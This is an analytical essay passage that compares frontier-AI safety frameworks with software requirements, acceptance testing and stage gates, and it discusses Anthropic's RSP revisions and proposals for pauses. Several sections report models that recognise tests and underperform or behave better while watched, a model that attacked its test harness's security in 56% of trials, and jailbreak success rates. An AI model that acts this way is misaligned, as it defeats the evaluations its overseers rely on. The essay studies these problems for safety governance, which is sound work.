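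Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support. Its 2023 policy would have required much stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation. If a model had reached the original threshold in the meantime, Anthropic might have paused its training for little benefit.

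But a high rate of false alarms doesn't show that a margin is too large. Suppose that safeguards for one model cost $20 million, and that they would prevent $2 billion of damage if the model was truly dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above

20 million ÷ 2 billion = 1%

At that probability, 99 out of 100 protected models would have been harmless without the safeguards. People insure their houses by the same reasoning, even though houses rarely burn down. This reasoning also suggests that companies left to themselves will choose margins that are too small, because they pay for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the damage.

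The objection is much stronger against a company that applies every safeguard at every warning. A company can avoid most of the expense by deciding separately when to build a safeguard and when to switch it on. In the earlier example, the company expected to need its safeguards in month 12 but wanted them ready by month 5.4. It could finish and test a filter by then, and leave it off for ordinary users until a model came closer to the threshold. The company would pay for the engineering several months early, but customers would notice no change.

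Testing can work in stages too. The 2023 policy allowed staff to begin with a simple multiple-choice test and run the slow, expensive tests only if a model did well on it. The current policy allows exemptions from the filters for users who have a good reason to ask dangerous-looking questions, after the company has checked who they are.

Some precautions are small enough to take even when a model is probably below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Writing a report is far less disruptive than a pause and makes staff look for the danger while there is still time to respond, but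 it doesn't stop a dangerous model from doing damage.

A company can also waste money by building the wrong safeguard. A filter for questions about viruses won't help if the next dangerous ability is imitating people's writing, and the company cannot measure its margin for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Early spending is less likely to be wasted if it goes into protections that work against many dangers, such as securing the model's parameters against theft or being able to suspend its use within minutes.

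## Requirements and acceptance tests for a system nobody specified

A developer would need fewer reserves if it could decide in advance what its model will be able to do. Software customers do this with *requirements*, written statements of what the finished system must do. An *acceptance test* then checks the system against them. The payroll project might require that overtime be paid at one and a half times the normal rate. The test would enter a week with ten hours of overtime and check the payslip.

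### How much requirements change

*Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that 20% to 53% of a project's original requirements change before it ends. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* (2018) surveyed 70 software professionals about their latest projects, and 43% reported that more than 30% of the requirements had changed. The most common reason was that people had learned something during the work, which respondents mentioned for 78% of projects, compared with 16% for outside events.

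In a 2002 survey, Zowghi and Nurmuliani found that unstable requirements significantly affected cost and schedule overruns. But Davis and colleagues argue that refusing to change requirements is at least as risky, because a requirement is only a record of what someone needs. If parliament changes the overtime rules halfway through the payroll project and the manager refuses to update the document, the system may arrive on time and pass every test but still pay people the wrong wages.

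The 2018 survey gives this argument some support. Among *agile* projects, which work in short iterations and expect the plan to change, 31% of those with many changes succeeded, compared with 15% of those with few. This advantage appeared only where teams delivered working software more than four times a year. Among non-agile projects, the success rate was 25% for those with few changes and zero for those with many, but only four had many. Respondents also judged their own projects, so the survey is better evidence that agile teams can cope with change than that change helps them.

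### Change control and cut features

*Change control* is a procedure for deciding which changes to accept. In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (2004), Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell followed one release of a large product for 16 months. Anyone on the project could submit a form with the proposed change, the reason for it and its likely effects. The project manager checked the form and sent it to reviewers. If they approved, engineers made the change and someone verified it. Staff submitted 78 requests, 42 of them about requirements. In the busiest month, nearly 17% of the requirements changed, but six months later none did. Forms often lacked a reason for the change or a complete analysis of its effects.

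Large projects often give these decisions to a *change control board*, which also decides which features to drop. Wnuk, Regnell and Karlsson (2009), in *What Happened to Our Features?*, studied three projects at a company with more than 5,000 employees. Staff estimated each feature's market value and cost, ranked the features and kept those that seemed worth building. The board then met weekly to add or remove features. The largest project considered 531 features and made 807 such changes in 39 weeks, about 21 a week. Removals outnumbered additions in all three projects, and many came late, after teams had probably put work into the features. *An Empirical Study on Decision making for Quality Requirements* (2018) found similar waste at another company, where engineers had already done some of the work on features that were eventually discarded, and those features had spent longer in the process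 than the ones that shipped.

The evidence that boards speed projects up is only modest. Irfan, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Expediting Time to Market*, surveyed 38 software organisations in Pakistan and found that those with better-rated boards brought products to market sooner. Respondents rated both the boards and the speed in the same questionnaire, so people on a project that was going well may simply have rated everything highly.

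Staff can also bypass the procedure. *Managing Requirements Change the Informal Way* (Hussain, Zowghi and colleagues, 2016) describes a project where the supplier's chief executive, who stood in for the client, asked for changes every two or three days. Developers felt unable to refuse and made small changes without filling in a form. Nobody told the testers, who then reported the changes as bugs.

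An AI developer can apply change control to its policies, tests and filters much as a software company would. Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy with a list of changes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons this way. It has also made changes informally. In its October 2024 review, it disclosed that staff had replaced the autonomy test named in the policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to. Anthropic thought the new test was better, and it may well have been, but an outsider reading the policy would have been wrong about which test the company was using.

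The model itself is much harder to control. Before approving a change to the overtime rule, a payroll engineer can look up which parts of the program use that rule. A developer has no equivalent way to look up what a change to a large model will affect, and training the model to behave differently in one situation may change its behaviour in others. The developer has to make the change and then test for side effects.

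### Targets without a specification

A trained model does have targets, such as a score on a programming benchmark, a response time and a running cost. In ordinary machine learning, targets and examples make up much of the specification. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes teams that write their requirements directly as test questions, scoring rules and pass marks, and run them throughout the system's life. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) explains that written rules can't fully define what such a system should do, so sample data must cover the rest.

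This can work well for a narrow task. A fraud detector receives a payment and returns a probability of fraud, so its developers know what kind of output to check even if they can't predict every answer. A frontier model, however, may receive any request someone can type. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

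The gap shows in the *definition of done*, the checklist a team agrees on for deciding when a piece of work is finished. For a payroll feature, the list might require that a colleague has reviewed the code, the tests pass and the manual is up to date. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine-learning project that had no written specification, separates criteria for accepting a result, assessing the system and judging the project worthwhile. A frontier model could meet all three kinds of criteria and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Its definition of done therefore needs upper limits on abilities as well as targets, but a developer can set limits only for abilities it has thought of.

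Even a known ability is hard to remove from a model. If the payroll board drops a feature that exports wages to a spreadsheet, an engineer can remove it by deleting its code. A model's ability to attack computers has no separate block of code to delete, and it overlaps with the ability to find and fix security flaws, which customers want. Developers therefore rely on less direct methods.

### Choosing the training data

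A developer can try to keep a model from learning an ability by leaving out the texts that teach it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that engineers should treat the dataset as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness and completeness. To show why words aren't enough, it gives the example of a specification that says "pedestrian" when its writers meant any person.

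Nobody can check the data by hand at frontier scale. A person who read 250 text fragments a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a million years to get through the 30 trillion that Microsoft AI used. So developers have to use automatic filters, which make mistakes. If the collection contains a million dangerous documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 10,000 remain.

Filtering pretraining data is most promising for rare facts that a model couldn't easily work out, such as the details of an unusual laboratory method. It is less promising for cyberattack skills, because a model can build them from ordinary programming knowledge. Developers also have to decide what to filter before pretraining. If they discover afterward that they kept the wrong documents, they can't remove them from the finished model, and repeating the run may take months.

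### Training refusals

Training a model to refuse certain requests takes fewer resources than removing its ability to fulfill them. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around them. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still get through. If each jailbreak has an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

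Refusal training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its capabilities intact. Anyone who stole the parameters could train the model further until it stopped refusing. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore exceed a capability threshold by as much as one that answers them all.

### One model, two sets of permissions

The closest thing to cutting a feature is restricting who may use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, announced two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved through a verification programme for either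 cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic had described a similar plan two years earlier, in which it would judge applicants by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was.

The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the risky requests. One advantage of this fallback over a refusal is that a student with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer.

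Anthropic said that these safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Most of the people affected may well have been harmless. Suppose a million users have one session each, 100 of them are attackers, and the safeguards act in 4% of sessions. Even if the safeguards catch all 100 attackers, the other 39,900 sessions they interrupt belong to ordinary users.

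Software companies also sell one program in several editions, with some features locked in the cheaper ones, but they know which code each lock covers. Fable's safeguards have to identify dangerous requests from the conversation, and the same request can come from a defender checking a company's software or a thief planning to break into it. Checking the user's identity helps because it provides information that isn't in the request.

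The boundary between the products is easier to change than the model is. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also kept a wider safety margin elsewhere because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that this would block some harmless work. A change control board makes the same kind of scope decisions, and its basic questions still apply: who needs the ability, what it is worth to them, and what else the change would affect.

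Access limits restrict customers much more effectively than they restrict anyone who can reach the model directly. Anthropic's own staff may need to use the model without the safeguards, and someone who stole the parameters could run the model without the filters. In ordinary software, none of these people can use a feature that the team never built.

### What a test result can show

Software acceptance tests mostly check that a system does what it should. Tests for dangerous abilities check for things the developer hopes the model can't do, which makes their results harder to interpret. A model that breaks into a test computer has the ability to do so, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have elicited it.

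In the October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included letting the model reason in writing before it answered and *best-of-N*, where testers take several attempts and keep the best. Leaving out best-of-N matters because an attacker can also try many times. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

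A model's abilities also depend on its tools, so a test result applies only to the model with the tools and permissions it had during the test. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra, for example, come from a version with special access, and ordinary users get a more restricted one. If a client added a new component to the payroll system, the supplier would normally repeat the acceptance test. But an AI company may not know that a customer has connected its model to a new tool, such as a program that scans networks for weak points.

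A high score can also mislead if the benchmark is *contaminated*, meaning that its problems or their solutions were in the training data, because the model may be remembering answers instead of working them out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Researchers had disclosed these flaws more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

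This was a good response to the problem. The new results make memorised answers an unlikely explanation for Astra's ability, and the two unknown flaws make it less likely still. But 20 problems give only a rough measurement. A model that solved 15 would have a measured success rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The set will also go out of date as people publish the solutions and later models train on them. Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system.

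Whether contamination is dangerous depends on the test. On a test of attack skills, it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may spend money on safeguards it doesn't need yet. On a test of refusals, it makes the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse the test questions without learning to refuse similar ones.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use. They might follow rules more carefully, or do worse on a dangerous task than they could. Acceptance tests assume that the system will behave the same way afterwards, and either change would undermine that assumption. OpenAI set traps for its models by giving them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that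 simulated a benchmark, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, since OpenAI had trained it to respect such limits, but a model could also score zero by recognising the traps. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic or compare them with records of real use, though neither rules the problem out.

When a model does well on most of the tests, the developer has to rely on judgement. Anthropic relied partly on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like" when it decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated AI research. A payroll client can settle an argument about overtime by checking a payslip, but no single result can settle whether a model could do the work of a research team, because that depends on which tasks matter and how much help the model gets.

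Who judges the system also matters. Software customers commonly run the acceptance test because the supplier wants to be paid and so has a reason to pass its own work. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is somewhat closer to a customer's test, although the company still writes the reports.

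### Is ordinary software any different?

A software engineer could reply that nobody fully specifies or tests a large program either. Thirty on/off settings have more than a billion combinations, and no team tests them all. In the project that Hussain and colleagues studied, staff had recorded only about 20% of the requirements in the official workbook, although company policy was to record them all. Software can even detect when it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

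The reply is right about incomplete specifications and tests, where software and AI models differ in degree. Software engineers developed methods for dealing with incomplete knowledge, such as testing with unexpected inputs and hiring outsiders to attack a system, and these methods are useful for models for the same reason. Machine-learning teams could also borrow more of them. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) finds that these teams mostly test properties such as accuracy and often neglect what the wider system needs, such as speed and robustness.

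The difference is larger once someone finds the unwanted behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers had written the code that detected the tests, and other engineers could find it and remove it. When a model detects a test, there may be no such code to remove, and nobody may have intended the behaviour. Unexpected behaviour in a payroll system is also usually a fault, such as a wrong total or a crash. In a frontier model it may be a new skill that works well and can be applied to many other tasks. Better methods for finding and removing abilities inside a model would narrow this difference. The board in Wnuk and colleagues' study could cut features late in the programme, but for now an AI developer can't plan on doing the same with a dangerous ability.

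A developer can still write a useful definition of done for a model. It would state which version the testers used, with which tools and safeguards, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and which dangers they looked for. It would also list the events that would make the results out of date, such as further training, a powerful new tool, or a user finding an ability the testers missed.

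## Gates: rules set in advance for going ahead or stopping

A definition of done lists what a team must check, but not who decides or what happens when a check fails. A gate sets out both in advance. In the process described by Robert Cooper, the management researcher who popularized gates in product development in the 1980s, the team hands over evidence that managers requested at the previous gate. The managers compare it with written criteria, and a named person or group with control of the budget chooses one of four options: go, stop, hold or redo.

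At the payroll project's last gate, the evidence is a set of payslips from both systems, the criterion is that they match, and the finance director decides. If 12 of 4,000 payslips are wrong, the director will probably tell the team to fix the fault and run the comparison again. If parliament is about to change the tax rules, holding the project for a month may be better. Stopping for good makes sense if the errors are so widespread that another system would be cheaper.

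Cooper let managers score a project on some criteria, such as market size, so that a strength could make up for a weakness. Other criteria were absolute. Safety criteria for an AI model should be absolute, because otherwise high profitability could make up for poor security.

Cooper also complained that many companies' gates rarely stopped a project. The projects were like express trains that slow down at some stations but are not meant to stop before the terminus.

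### Why failing projects continue

Suppose the payroll project has cost $8 million so far. Finishing it will cost another $6 million, and the finished system will be worth $5 million. The company should stop, because finishing would cost $1 million more than the system is worth, and the $8 million can't be recovered either way. Managers often continue in such cases, partly because stopping means admitting the loss. Researchers call this *escalation of commitment*.

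In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund and then learned that it had done badly. In the next round, they gave the same part about $13 million of the $20 million available. Students who learned that somebody else had made the same bad choice gave it about $9 million.

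Software projects often escalate too. Mark Keil and colleagues surveyed information systems auditors and reported in 2000 that 30% to 40% of projects showed some escalation. Of the explanations they tested, the one that best distinguished these projects from the rest was that people push harder to finish when the end seems near. An AI developer may be similarly reluctant to stop a pretraining run with two weeks left, even though a dangerous ability may well appear in those weeks.

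Setting the criteria in advance helps because people don't yet have a failure to defend. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less extra money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. In a 1997 study, William Boulding and colleagues gave managers a failing product launch to deal with. Better information did little to reduce the managers' commitment to the product, but a stopping rule fixed before the launch did reduce it, and so did passing the decision to someone new.

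Denver's new airport shows how an outsider can help a troubled project. Its automated baggage system kept failing, and the city repeatedly postponed the opening. In 1994, the city hired a German consulting firm, which recommended building an ordinary cart system as a backup. The airport opened in February 1995, sixteen months late.

A stopping rule can also end a project too soon. Circored, the iron-ore plant with a year of breakdowns, eventually worked, but under a strict rule its owners might have closed it before it did.

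Frontier AI companies have the same weaknesses as other project teams, so this research is a good reason for them to set their criteria early. But a rule that corrects a company's own mistakes won't remove its conflict of interest over a dangerous model. Stopping a hopeless payroll project saves a company money, while holding back a dangerous model may mean giving up its best product to protect mostly people outside the company.

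### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds as their criteria. A *risk threshold* is instead the largest chance of harm the decision-maker will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other.

Suppose 50 people a year would try to build a biological weapon. Each has a 0.01% chance of success alone and a 1% chance with the model's help. If the model helps all of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

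1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If safeguards stop the model from helping 19 out of 20 of them, the chance falls to about 3%. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone would give the same result for both. A risk threshold of 1% would rule out both, and the company would have to improve its safeguards further.

Risk thresholds measure what people care about, but they depend on numbers that nobody knows. If 500 people would try instead of 50, the 3% becomes 26%. Nuclear engineers can use risk thresholds because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but AI companies have no such records for bioweapon attempts. Leonie Koessler and colleagues therefore suggested in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which can then guide most decisions. This is sensible because a company then has to explain why it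 put a threshold where it did, but doesn't have to measure a tiny probability before every release.

A company also has to choose between *absolute risk* and *marginal risk*, the risk its model adds to that from other models. Marginal risk can make every release look acceptable. If five companies' models each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in a country that would tolerate 0.5 in total, each company can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger from the other four. Together, though, they add 1.5 points, three times the limit.

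### Testing against the clock

A gate also needs good evidence, which takes time to gather. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, where they had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

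A simple model shows what is at stake. If testers need 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60)

The testers have a 95% chance of finding the ability in six months but only an 11% chance in one week. If automation lets them do ten times as much work per day, their chance in one week rises to 69%. This assumes that more work of the same sort would find the ability, which may be false if someone first has to think of looking for it.

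Anthropic had a much smaller timing problem in 2024. It disclosed that October that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Staff had used the delay to improve their elicitation. The company extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests.

The three-day delay hardly matters, and a better test was probably worth the wait. It is less reassuring that the company then doubled the three-month deadline. It could have kept the deadline and allowed short extensions with written reasons.

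Criteria can also change as a deadline approaches. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next level of security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. Previously, that level had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and the narrower goal may have been the only realistic one. But criteria are written early so that people set them without knowing the result, which is no longer the case a week before they have to meet them.

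### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy came close to a gate in Cooper's sense. The company grouped its safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, tied each level to what a model could do, and committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

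The commitment always had an exception, which widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

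Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and keeping complete logs of its AI development.

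Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If a competitor has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. It will also follow its own industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

The table compares the two versions as gates.

| Part of the gate | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
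|---|---|---|
| Evidence due | Capability tests | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Criterion | The safeguards required for that level of capability are in place | Anthropic judges that the benefits justify the risks |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Anthropic, with approval from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust if it relies on marginal risk |
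| If the model fails | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | Anthropic may go ahead, but has to publish its reasoning |

The evidence has improved. A *Risk Report* covers all the models Anthropic has released, and unreleased ones that the company thinks add significant risk. It describes the dangers, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways in which Anthropic's own assessment could be wrong. For example, its models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or might recognise tests more often. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

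Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals with target dates. It describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders who win rewards for reporting them. According to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early. So a goal can lead to work even without a penalty for missing it, although this one didn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

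Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, for instance, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026. In November, shortly before the company went public, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Such news would have raised the question of whether training had to stop under version 2.2, but under version 3 crossing a threshold leads to more safety work and more reporting.

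### Did the gate lose its force?

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one company pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet, but is likely enough to prepare for.

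Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also argues that the old rules had bad effects on staff. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training, perhaps for years, because nobody knew how to protect a model from the best-funded governments. The people judging the tests therefore had a strong reason to find that the model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but says the pressure was real. The distant safety goals were also so daunting that they gave staff little guidance on what to work on.

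Karnofsky also argues that there is no clear moment to stop. Anthropic applied its stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during that time would have had trouble convincing others that there was an emergency.

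The critics mostly accept that the old commitment was unworkable, but object that people had relied on it. Mowshowitz collects examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which employees said the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking a promise.

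Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a threshold without safeguards. The old exception let it relax its safeguards when a rival was crossing without them, so the argument about rivals doesn't explain the change.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two sides. They disliked the change at first, because losing the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report. But they had never thought a pause likely. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, because a company relying on the exception would have been tempted to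 argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would be a large burden, and outsiders could check whether it kept both promises.

Karnofsky's point about pressure on the testers is the best argument for the change, because a gate is useless if the people running it have too much to lose by reporting a failure. But Anthropic could have kept a strict rule and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Companies have external auditors for the same reason. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisation could yet do that work. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to hire such organisations would help to create them. Anthropic has since brought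 in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, which weakens its original objection.

Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026. A company can evidently stop without having committed to do so in advance, but outsiders could not have predicted from the policy when Anthropic would stop.

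### What a pause costs, and who pays

The argument over lone pauses is easier to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion and lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The pause is worth

0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

to society as a whole, so the company should pause. But the company would bear only part of the loss, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If its share is $1 trillion, the pause is worth

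0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

to the company. It would be paying $2 billion to gain $1 billion, so it doesn't pause. It would need to bear at least $2 trillion of the loss, or 40%, before pausing paid for itself. Nobody in this example has made a mistake or fallen for escalation of commitment. The company has judged the risk correctly and still makes the wrong choice for everyone else.

Rivals can also change what a pause is worth to society. Suppose the pause lets a less careful company take the lead, which adds 0.04 points of risk. The net reduction is then 0.06 points, and the pause is worth $3 billion instead of $5 billion. If the rival's lead adds 0.1 points, the pause has no safety benefit. Anthropic's case for version 3 relies on this added risk being large, but nobody has measured it. It probably varies with the length of the pause, since a two-week delay is unlikely to change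 who leads the industry and a two-year delay almost certainly would.

Now suppose there are two similar companies, each of which would bear $1 trillion of the loss. A pause by either lowers the risk by 0.1 points and is therefore worth $1 billion to each of them. Of the $2 billion that a lone pause costs, $0.5 billion is the cost of delay and $1.5 billion is business that moves to the rival. If both pause, no business moves. The first company's results, in billions of dollars, are:

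| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +1.5 | −1 |
| Company continues | +2.5 | 0 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race. But each is better off continuing whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement both continue and end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

A penalty can solve it. A company that secretly breaks the agreement gains $1 billion (2.5 − 1.5), so if inspectors would catch it one time in four, the fine has to be more than $4 billion. Detection could well be that unreliable. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued during a pause might take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

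Karnofsky doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause only as an opportunity. In the example, a company that thought the disaster impossible would expect to lose $0.5 billion from a shared pause, so it would never volunteer for one. If Karnofsky is right, an agreement among willing companies won't be enough, and governments would have to require the others to pause.

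### Gates that rivals share

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would commit not to pass a common limit until it reached some milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which is another way of stating a model's loss:

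perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a value that companies agree not to go below.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal includes a possible measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,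 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The example of the two companies suggests that the missing penalty is the most important of these gaps.

Perplexity does have a great advantage for a gate, because developers can forecast a model's loss from small runs. A company could therefore tell before paying for a large run whether the model would cross the limit. Developers can't forecast any benchmark score as reliably. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not account for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computation alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

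The disadvantages are serious, though. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured before that stage, when a model has yet to learn much of its skill at science and programming, so a company that had reached the limit could go on improving the same pretrained model for months.

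Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters by comparing reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the best models' scores (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held at the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so even a cap that halved their speed would only return the company to its earlier pace. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and companies that could improve their models only through later training would presumably put more effort into it.

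A perplexity limit would therefore work better as an early gate than as the only one. A company could be required to stop and present evidence when its model reached the limit, while the decision to release would depend on tests of the finished model.

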